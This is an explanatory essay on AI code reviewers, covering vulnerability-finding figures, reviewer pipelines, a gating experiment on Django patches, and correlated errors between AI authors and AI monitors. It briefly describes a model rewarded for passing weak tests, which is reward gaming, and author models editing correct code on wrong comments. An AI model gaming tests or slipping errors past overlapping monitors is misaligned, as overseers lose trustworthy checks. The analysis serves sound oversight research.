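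Reviewers can confirm a flaw they could never have found if the model demonstrates it, but they still have to judge how serious it is. If a model reports that employees can read each other's payslips, it can also supply a request that retrieves someone else's payslip. Anyone with a test copy of the system can send that request and see whether it works. Glasswing works in much this way. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, try to reproduce each vulnerability before reporting it to the software's maintainers. By May they had assessed 1,752 vulnerabilities in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They found 90.6% to be valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so nearly a third of the valid findings were less serious than the model had estimated.

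A failing test also demonstrates a bug, as long as its expected answer is right. OpenAI found that tests taken from real pull requests can be too strict for judging other solutions, because they were written to check one particular change.

Demonstrations take time to check, too. On November 2, a dashboard by Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. That figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Anthropic says the firms may sometimes be wrong and that the number of fixes is a more reliable but slower measure. Maintainers had fixed 629 by November 2.

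Maintainers can reach quite different verdicts. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The other nine were still awaiting assessment, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck argues that results like these cast doubt on the 94.2%.

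One project can't overturn a figure based on thousands of findings, and Anthropic also sends many reports to maintainers without any outside check. The firms and the maintainers may also be answering different questions, since a fault can be real without being a vulnerability, for instance if an attacker could never reach it in normal use. Some of VulnCheck's other criticism is weaker. VulnCheck counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, compared with 629 on the dashboard, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, concluded that part of VulnCheck's case depends on a reading that Anthropic's figures don't support.

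Outsiders have trouble settling such disputes because the details of unfixed vulnerabilities have to stay secret. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The ledger helps a little because it contains a digital fingerprint of each finding, so when Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that it hasn't altered them. Until then, outsiders can't check whether the finding is real.

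Some findings can't be demonstrated, such as a complaint that code is confusing or that a design will cause trouble later. An organization can have two people judge each of these independently, without knowing who reported it, and record how often they disagree. Crupi and colleagues disagreed on 9 of the first 30 when they judged whether the model's extra comments were meaningful. The organization can also mix in cases it has already settled, much as METR included changes that the projects had merged, to see how often the judges get those wrong. Even good judges can't reliably tell whether a model that disagrees with them is better or worse than they are, so it is best to report these findings separately from the demonstrated ones. A model's lead in demonstrated vulnerabilities is good evidence of its skill at finding vulnerabilities, but much weaker evidence that it can recognize a bad design.

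## Setting up an AI reviewer

A team can buy an AI reviewer or build one from a general coding model. Recent products use several agents. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a tier of Copilot in which eight agents combine their findings. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched a new set of review agents in November. OpenAI and Anthropic have explained how their earlier reviewers work and how developers responded.

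### From a change to a ranked list of findings

An AI reviewer checking the holiday overtime change starts with the diff, the author's description and a copy of the whole codebase. It might search for every place that uses the pay function and find that the payslip program already multiplies holiday pay by two. Most early AI reviewers saw only the diff and a little surrounding code, so they often missed how a change interacted with the rest of the program. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the full repository and let it run code. With this access, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

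The reviewer now has the hypothesis that the company will double holiday pay twice. In the Code Review system that Anthropic launched in March 2026, several agents work in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. Another agent's hypothesis might be that the new code rounds cents wrongly.

The reviewer can test both ideas by running the program. The first suspicion is right if the payslip for eight hours of holiday overtime shows $640 instead of $320, and the reviewer can drop the second if the cents are correct. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex to run code and tests during reviews, but agents seem to do so rarely. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 changes from open-source projects. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, ran code in only 9.7% of its turns and spent most of the others reading and searching.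 Some agents missed bugs because they relied on a misleading comment or description.

A separate step in Anthropic's system then checks each suspected bug against what the code actually does and discards false positives. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a later arrangement in which several verifier agents vote on each finding, although copies of one model may make the same mistakes. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. Anthropic separates important bugs from minor "nits" and from bugs that predate the change. The order matters to a busy reader, and agents seem to get it mostly right. In tests by Yang and colleagues, 89% of the bugs that agents found were among their first three findings.

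None of this would reveal the midnight rule if the overtime agreement weren't in the repository, but a team can supply such knowledge in a file of review instructions. In Anthropic's system, the file can also redefine what counts as important, limit the number of nits, or require the reviewer to cite a line of code for every claim about behavior. Anthropic advises keeping the file short, because a long one dilutes the rules that matter most.

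The reviewer can reread a change each time the author submits a fix, and if both are models, this can go on for a long time. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one change at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds overnight. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that the team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The team also turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer and drops any new prompt, tool or model that doesn't raise the reviewer's score.

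### What the companies' figures show

Trębacz and colleagues report that authors within OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's Codex agent wrote entirely by itself. Authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. More than 80% of the reactions developers left on comments were positive.

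Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The AI reviewer found something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. A team with 100 changes a day would pay about $2,000 a day to review each change once, and several times that to review each one again after every edit.

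None of these figures measures missed defects. A reviewer that found only one defect in ten, all of them obvious, and never raised a false alarm would do very well on all of the figures except perhaps the share of changes with comments.

They are also weaker evidence of precision than they look, because marking a finding as incorrect takes effort, and the 1% excludes bad comments that engineers simply ignore. Trębacz (2025), in a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. More than once, Trębacz had thought a comment on familiar code was wrong and learned only after an hour of digging that it was right.

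Authors, particularly models, may also act on wrong comments. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave GitHub Copilot's review comments to Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet. On five changes that had nothing wrong with them, both models edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. If a reviewer were scored by how many of its comments authors act on, each of these edits would count as a success.

Wang reports the share of merged changes to Claude Code's codebase that the team later had to undo, a measure closer to what users experience. From June to September 2026, that share fell by more than 40% while the number of merged changes more than doubled. The lower share is encouraging, but if it fell by exactly 40% and the number of changes exactly doubled, the team would have undone 20% more changes than before. The team also used several other checks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the AI reviewer.

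Benchmarks built from known bugs measure how many bugs a reviewer misses, and their results vary widely. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the best agent's top five comments included 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards, or 71.9% overall. A model released about five months earlier scored 47.7% overall. The average review cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) compared eight agents on 265 known vulnerabilities, and their recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest systems they tried detected only about a third of known defects.

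The higher figures may not hold on a company's own code. When Yang and colleagues tested the agents on two large private repositories, performance dropped by as much as 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. All of these benchmarks also leave out bugs that nobody has found yet, which may well be the hardest.

Yang and colleagues also tested ways to improve recall. A prompt that encouraged the agent to explore more widely improved detection by 5.8% and added about 10% to the cost. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. A team should probably try a better prompt before it pays for more agents.

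### When a finding is worth a comment

A comment takes up the reader's time even when it is right. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to favor comments with a high expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the payroll reviewer estimates a 90% chance that the company will double holiday pay twice. Fixing this before release would save 240 minutes of correcting payslips. A developer needs 10 minutes to check the comment, and a false alarm does another 15 minutes' worth of harm through needless edits and lost trust. The reviewer also estimates a 30% chance that a report rounds a total wrongly, which would take only 20 minutes to fix after release.

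| Finding (invented figures) | Calculation in minutes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday pay doubled twice | 0.9 × 240 − 10 − 0.1 × 15 | +204.5 |
| Rounding error in a report | 0.3 × 20 − 10 − 0.7 × 15 | −14.5 |

The reviewer should post the first comment and keep the other to itself. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth making:

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

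This is 25/255, or about 10%, for the payroll error and 25/35, or about 71%, for the rounding error. A single confidence threshold for all comments is therefore a poor choice, because a doubtful warning about a serious defect can be worth more than a confident remark about a trivial one.

The time needed to check a comment also depends on who checks it. If checking takes an hour, as it did for Trębacz, the threshold for the payroll error rises to 29%, and the rounding comment is never worth making. This is a particular problem when the model is the better programmer, because a less skilled developer needs longer to work out whether the model is right. A demonstration, such as a wrong payslip, makes checking faster.

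The probabilities and estimates of harm are guesses. A model's stated confidence can be far from its actual accuracy, and its estimates of harm may not account for the fact that a function feeds the payroll of four hundred people. The team can at least tell it which parts of the program would cause serious harm if they were wrong.

### Precision for people, recall for training

Companies also use automated reviewers to score code while they train a model to write it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that one reviewer shouldn't do both jobs.

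A reviewer used during training should favor recall. Nobody has to read its objections, and a false alarm lowers the score of one good program among thousands, which is wasteful but usually tolerable. A missed defect is worse because training rewards the program that contains it, making the model more likely to write similar ones. Wen and colleagues saw this happen when they rewarded a model for passing two simple tests. A training reviewer can also have extra information about the task, so it doesn't need to guess what the developer wanted. But if it keeps objecting to the same harmless habit, it will teach the model to write overcautious code.

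An AI reviewer whose comments are shown to people has to guess at their intentions, and they will stop reading the comments if most are wrong. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall for this reason. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), Claude Code, with either of two models, found 23–29% of the known issues in a benchmark, but only 7–8% of its comments matched one. The paper's own system, which discards comments that the diff directly contradicts, found 12–20% of the issues, and 25–38% of its comments matched. A developer would read about 13 comments for each known issue at a precision of 8%, and fewer than three at 38%. Some unmatched comments were probably right, so the true precision of both systems is likely higher.

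Changing the prompt can easily shift a reviewer between accepting wrong code and rejecting correct code, sometimes by accident. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that when they asked GPT-4o for more than a bare verdict, the number of wrong programs it accepted on one benchmark fell from 19 to zero, but the number of correct ones it rejected rose from 184 to 451. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) replicated the test with six newer reviewers and found that asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false alarm rate from 10.6% to 16.0%. The false acceptance rate was about 1% either way, so the change did almost nothing to help the reviewers catch wrong programs. Asking for a fix may lead a model to look for faults in correct code.

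A team can also use both settings on the same change. Wang says Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before anyone asks a person to look. This early review can favor recall, because a model checks the comments, and the comments that reach people can be fewer and more certain. But the needless edits in *Fixed or Deleted?* suggest that the author model needs to be allowed to reject comments and to have a way to test whether they are right.

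### An experiment with 90 patches

Some teams use an AI reviewer as a gate that accepts or rejects each change instead of just commenting. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures how well three Claude models do this. Shen develops a coding tool that uses such a gate.

The researchers took 90 patches (proposed fixes) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but those tests let some wrong patches through. After stricter tests based on the official fixes and a recheck of every label, 55 patches were classed as wrong and 35 as correct.

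Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers, for a total of 810 reviews. Each reviewer had the issue text and the whole repository, and could run code and write its own tests. It had no internet access and could not see the official fix. It was prompted to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

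| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
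| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

The AI reviewer accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches in every setting. That is far above the 1% in the replication, but Shen and colleagues used only wrong patches that had passed a set of tests, which excluded the easy mistakes. A team that runs tests before review also gives its reviewer only patches that have passed.

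More effort helped all three models, but at different levels. Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, but only one more at high than at medium. Going from medium to high, Sonnet caught 6 more and Haiku caught 7 more. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, and 6 of them were wrong. Shen and colleagues had registered their plan in advance only for Opus, so the results for Sonnet and Haiku are more tentative.

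Across all settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the written feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong. For Opus at high effort, the feedback described the defect in 14 of 25 wrong acceptances. A team that looks only at the verdict would miss these descriptions. But the team would also have to read the feedback on good patches, and the paper doesn't report how many distracting remarks that feedback contained.

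Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable. A model judged whether each issue required the behavior that the stricter test checked. Of the 55 wrong patches, it judged that the behavior was not required for 32, was required for 6, and was unclear from the issue for 14. The other 3 had no failing test. A similar case in payroll software would be a request for double holiday pay, with a hidden test that also expects the program to refuse negative hours. A patch that ignores negative hours fails the test, but whether it is wrong depends on what the payroll office wanted.

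Without the 32 disputed patches, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of 23 wrong patches, or 35%. It accepted only 1 of the 6 whose issue clearly required the tested behavior. The remaining sample is too small to show that high effort beats low for any model. The judge was Opus 5.5 itself, and no person checked its answers, so it may have excused the mistakes it tends to make as a reviewer. We don't know whether the actual false acceptance rate is closer to 45% or 35%, but even 35% is too high for a reviewer working alone.

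The model may also have memorized some of the fixes during training. For 38 of 67 issues, Opus could write every line of the official fix that wasn't already in the issue text, given only that text. At high effort, it accepted wrong patches more often on these issues (57%) than on the others (31%). It may have accepted patches that looked like the memorized fix, or these issues may have been harder to review. Results on private code could be better or worse.

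The experiment covered one project and one company's models. It tested a light reviewer that typically took less than a minute and cost at most about 12 cents. Anthropic's commercial system takes 20 minutes and costs more than a hundred times as much. A deeper review might catch many more of these patches, but nobody has published that comparison.

### What a gate buys

An AI reviewer that misses some wrong changes still removes others. The stricter tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original tests. Suppose Opus at high effort reviews 1,000 such patches, 167 of them wrong, with the same error rates as in the experiment.

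| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches (167) | 76 | 91 |
| Correct patches (833) | 785 | 48 |

The gate accepts 861 patches, of which 76 (8.8%) are wrong. That share is 9.1% at medium effort and 10.3% with Haiku at high effort. Raising the false alarm rate from 6% to 10% would increase the 8.8% only to 9.2%, because false alarms mostly affect how many good patches the gate rejects and the team has to recover.

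The same calculation works for any share of wrong patches if we use odds, meaning the number of wrong patches for each correct one:

odds after the gate = odds before × false acceptance rate / (1 − false alarm rate)

For Opus at high effort, the multiplier is 0.455 / 0.943, or about 0.48, so the gate roughly halves the odds that a patch is wrong, whether the author is good or bad.

At 12 cents each, 1,000 reviews cost $120, or about $1.30 for each wrong patch caught. Developers' time costs far more. If a developer needs 20 minutes to look into each of the 139 rejections, the total is about 46 hours, or half an hour for each wrong patch caught. The gate pays for itself if a wrong patch would cost more after release than the review fee and that half hour of work, as it surely would in a payroll system.

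If the 32 disputed patches were correct, and the same proportion holds among the 167, only about 70 of the 1,000 incoming patches are wrong. The gate accepts about 24 of those, so about 3% of accepted patches are wrong instead of 9%. But about two thirds of its rejections are mistaken, up from a third, because it also rejects many of the patches that had only failed an overly strict test. A team that hasn't settled what its software must do can't tell which of these error rates apply to its gate.

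The gate, like a human reviewer, becomes less useful as the author improves. If only 20 of 1,000 patches are wrong, it catches 11 of them but also rejects 56 correct ones.

A second gate would halve the odds again only if it caught different mistakes. Asking the same reviewer twice probably won't do that. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches again at high effort, it gave each one the same verdict as before.

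## Keeping the AI reviewer's errors separate from the author's

A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same wrong changes as the first. Using the same model as author and reviewer can cause a similar problem, because a model that gets a rule wrong when writing code may get it wrong again when reviewing that code.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Opus 5.5 at high effort approved about 45% of the wrong Django patches. Suppose a team has two reviewers like this and merges only the changes that both approve. The share of wrong changes that get past both is

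p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is each reviewer's false acceptance rate and r is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are independent, and 1 means that both reviewers miss exactly the same changes.

| Correlation | Wrong changes that both approve | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 41% |
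| 0.5 | 33% | 28% |
| 1 | 45% | 0% |

The last column is the second reviewer's usual recall multiplied by (1 − r). At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches at most half of what the first missed, however good both become. Two reviewers who each miss 5% of wrong changes would both miss 0.25% of them if their misses were independent, but 2.6%, about ten times as many, at a correlation of 0.5.

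The second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer rejects 6% of correct changes, together they reject 11.6% if their false alarms are independent and 8.8% if the correlation is 0.5. Some models reject far more than 6%. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs and rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. All but one model missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, so a second reviewer would have had few bugs left to catch and might have rejected many correct designs.

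Correlation between the author's and reviewer's errors is harder to see. Suppose the author model treats a night shift as belonging entirely to the day it starts. If the reviewer does too, it will approve the payroll defect every time, even if it catches 80% of defects in general. A reviewer's average recall can therefore be much higher than its recall on a particular author's mistakes.

### Programs that fail together

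Software engineers studied this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the system runs them all and uses the majority's answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

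Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

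About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student overlooked a case when checking whether three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them correct.

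Knight and Leveson also cautioned that their result came from a single application. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that the critics described it inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five agent systems, using models from several companies, produced 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs then failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle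 of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle sometimes contains them.

Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the 387 came from one very poor program, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. The worst groups still failed 419 times because at least two of their three programs were wrong on the same inputs. A second check seems to work well against one author's unusual mistakes, but much less well against mistakes that many authors tend to make.

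### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies.

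Two accurate models will agree on most questions just because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Error consistency, a measure that researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, does this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, models with independent errors agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. If they actually agree on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. When two reviewers have the same error rate, k equals the correlation r in the earlier formula.

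*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends this into a measure called CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to every possible answer. A score of 0 means two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy, and 1 is the maximum. A team whose reviewers only accept or reject changes can use the simpler k, because two wrong verdicts on the same change are always the same verdict.

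Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The effect was smaller but still present after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

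These studies used exam-style questions and models that are now old. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a newer study that also wasn't about code, found the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. We don't know how strongly current models' errors correlate in code review, but a team shouldn't assume that models from different companies make independent errors.

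### When a model reviews its own code

Many teams use the same model to write and review code. The model might be too lenient with its own work, or it might miss the same kinds of errors in review that it missed when writing.

The first problem is fairly easy to avoid. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate patches they had written. In a new conversation, the models rated a correct patch above a wrong one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the rating request followed in the same conversation, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In a related test on insecure patches, telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference. Starting a new session for each review takes little beyond the time to reread the code.

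Models also show little favoritism when they don't know who wrote the code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, had models choose the better of two solutions, one of them their own. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly preferred its own work, and the preference disappeared once the researchers removed comments and standardized variable names. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no favoritism when four models revised drafts against requirements that a program could check.

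A new session doesn't give the model new knowledge, though, so its blind spots remain. OpenAI uses the same model to review code as it does to write code in Codex. Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer less and less compute and measured how many known issues it still found. It found a substantial share of them even with little compute, but its recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by humans.

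The difference could come from shared blind spots or from Codex's mistakes being harder for any reviewer to find. The known issues came from comments by an earlier version of the reviewer that people had confirmed, so a defect that neither version could detect would be missing from the test. Trębacz and colleagues said that the deployed reviewer remained similarly effective on both kinds of code, and acknowledged that they had no clean way to measure whether checking was still easier for the model than writing.

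### Claude and Codex review each other

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to have a different model review the code. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard contest problems. Each then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It returned either the original program or a revised one, and hidden tests checked whether that program was correct.

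| Author | Reviewer | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | – | – | 71.6% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 | 84.5% |
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 | 89.7% |
| Claude | None | – | – | 91.4% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 | 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 | 82.8% |

Review by the other model helped Codex's code but hurt Claude's. Claude fixed 26 of Codex's 33 wrong programs, five more than Codex fixed itself. But Codex fixed no more of Claude's ten wrong programs than Claude did, and it broke 13 of Claude's correct ones. In one case it replaced a working method for finding running medians with one that failed.

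Claude was the better programmer on these problems, so the results may reflect its skill more than any difference in blind spots. The experiment can't separate the two. It probably also overstates the harm that a weaker reviewer does in practice, because a reviewer that only comments can't overwrite a correct program. In at least one case, Claude fixed a program without finding a bug, by removing formatting that had stopped the test system from reading it.

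Claude's reviews of Codex's programs cost about $0.25 per task, or $1.40 for each additional correct program. Codex's reviews of its own work cost about $0.12 per task, or $0.95 for each additional correct program. Claude working alone was cheaper ($0.23 per task against $0.44) and slightly more accurate than Codex with Claude as its reviewer. A team that can choose which model writes its code should compare the price of a second review with the price of a better author.

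*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) separated skill from difference a little better by comparing pairs of reviews. Song added 150 errors to 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 43% of the errors between them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found about 52%, not significantly worse than the mixed pair. The mixed pair also found less than the 64% expected from independent reviewers with the same individual results. By the usual formula, the correlation between its two reviews was about 0.3.

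The study is small, and its records for the Claude reviews are incomplete. An automatic matcher decided which errors each reviewer had found, and nobody checked it by hand. On the ten programs, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 overall, so much of the benefit from crossing models may have come from the tutorials and scripts. Together, the two experiments suggest that some difference between the two models helps, but less than the second model's skill as a reviewer.

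### Four ways to make a second check more independent

**Another developer's model** is easy to try, but the team has to pay a second supplier and trust it with the code. It also makes mistakes of its own. In Song's study, a rough keyword count attributed 136 of 1,995 false alarms from the other companies' models to claims that features or tools used in the work did not exist.

Reviewers could be given different information. One could get the overtime agreement, while another gets only the code, without the author's explanation or comments. The first might notice the midnight rule, and the second can't be misled by comments it never sees. But someone has to find the agreement and keep it current, and a reviewer without the requirements can't tell whether the code meets them. Withholding information alone doesn't reliably improve reviews. When Song withheld the original request, the combined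 score for recall and precision rose by two to three points for the two weaker models but didn't improve for the strongest.

**A reviewer that runs code** gets output that doesn't depend on how the model reads the code. The model still chooses what to run and what answer to expect, so it may never test a case such as a night shift. The team also needs a safe test copy of the system, and each review takes longer.

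Non-AI tools such as compilers and static analyzers, which search code for known patterns of error, apply fixed rules rather than habits learned from the same training data as the author. One of Knight and Leveson's programs failed 607 times because a function didn't set its result in one case. None of the compilers they used checked for this, but many modern ones do. Another program failed 1,297 times because the programmer had typed the wrong index, *i* instead of *j*. That was valid code, so a compiler would not have rejected it. Such tools are cheap to run, but people have to sort through their false alarms, and no general tool checks code against the company's overtime rules.

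I expect the last two to add the most independence for ordinary technical defects, because some of their evidence comes from outside any language model. Different information is probably the best choice for defects like the midnight rule.

### Testing whether it worked

A team can test any of these on changes it already knows are wrong, ideally ones the author model wrote. Suppose the team has 200 such changes.

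| Invented counts | Second check rejects | Second check approves |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer rejects (110) | 90 | 20 |
| First reviewer approves (90) | 30 | 60 |

The second check catches 120 of the 200 wrong changes, or 60%. If it were independent of the first reviewer, it would catch about 60% in both rows. Instead, it catches 82% of the changes the first reviewer caught and only 33% of those the first reviewer missed. As a result, 60 wrong changes get past both, compared with the 36 expected under independence. The correlation between the two checks is about 0.49.

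A low correlation isn't enough to justify a second check. A reviewer that tossed a coin would be independent, but it would also reject half of all correct changes. The team should compare candidates by how many of the first reviewer's misses they catch, how many correct changes they reject, and how much they cost. The candidates should include a second run of the first reviewer, since another review by the same model may also catch some of its misses.

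The 33% is based on only 90 misses, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 24% to 44%, and small differences between candidates mean little. The team should repeat the test whenever it changes either model, because a newer model may miss fewer defects but share more of its misses with the other reviewer.

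## Combining a human reviewer with an AI reviewer

The second check can also be a person, who probably shares fewer blind spots with an AI reviewer than another model does. But *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 on people working with AI, and found that on average the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combination typically beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining them also tended to hurt performance on decisions and improve it on creating content.

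The average loss disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, and all of the experiments predate current models. The pattern is still a concern for software teams because approving a change is a decision. Once a model is better than a team's reviewers, the team is in the situation where combining humans and AI usually gives worse results than the AI alone.

### Why a weaker reviewer can make the verdict worse

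Suppose an AI reviewer gives the right verdict on 900 of 1,000 changes, and a human reviewer can overrule it. If the human corrects 40 of the AI's 100 wrong verdicts but overrules 45 of its 900 right ones, the pair is right on 895 changes, five fewer than the AI alone.

If the AI is right with probability a, the person improves on it only if

share of wrong verdicts she overrules / share of right verdicts she overrules > a / (1 − a)

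The ratio has to exceed 3 when the AI is right 75% of the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. So the reviewer has to be more selective as the model improves, even though its remaining mistakes are harder for her to spot. The formula counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a team that would rather delay several good changes than release one bad one can accept a lower ratio when she rejects changes that the AI approved.

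Combining lists of defects is easier than combining verdicts, because a weaker reviewer can add real findings without removing any. In the invented payroll test, the human reviewer found 59 of 120 seeded defects and the model found 80. If their misses were independent within each kind of defect, together they would find about 100. About 17 of the 20 defects she added would be wrongly applied payroll rules, so her time is best spent checking how the code applies those rules.

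The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because the people and the AI systems made different errors. These groups pooled separate opinions, which is different from showing one person the AI's opinion and asking her to decide.

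A person who sees the AI's answer first may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it. Suppose she catches 60% of wrong changes on her own, and an AI gate misses 45%, as Opus 5.5 did with the Django patches. If she reads the approved changes as carefully as before and her misses are independent of the gate's, only 18% of wrong changes get past both. If the AI's approval makes her less careful and she catches only 11%, then 40% get past both, the same as if she reviewed alone.

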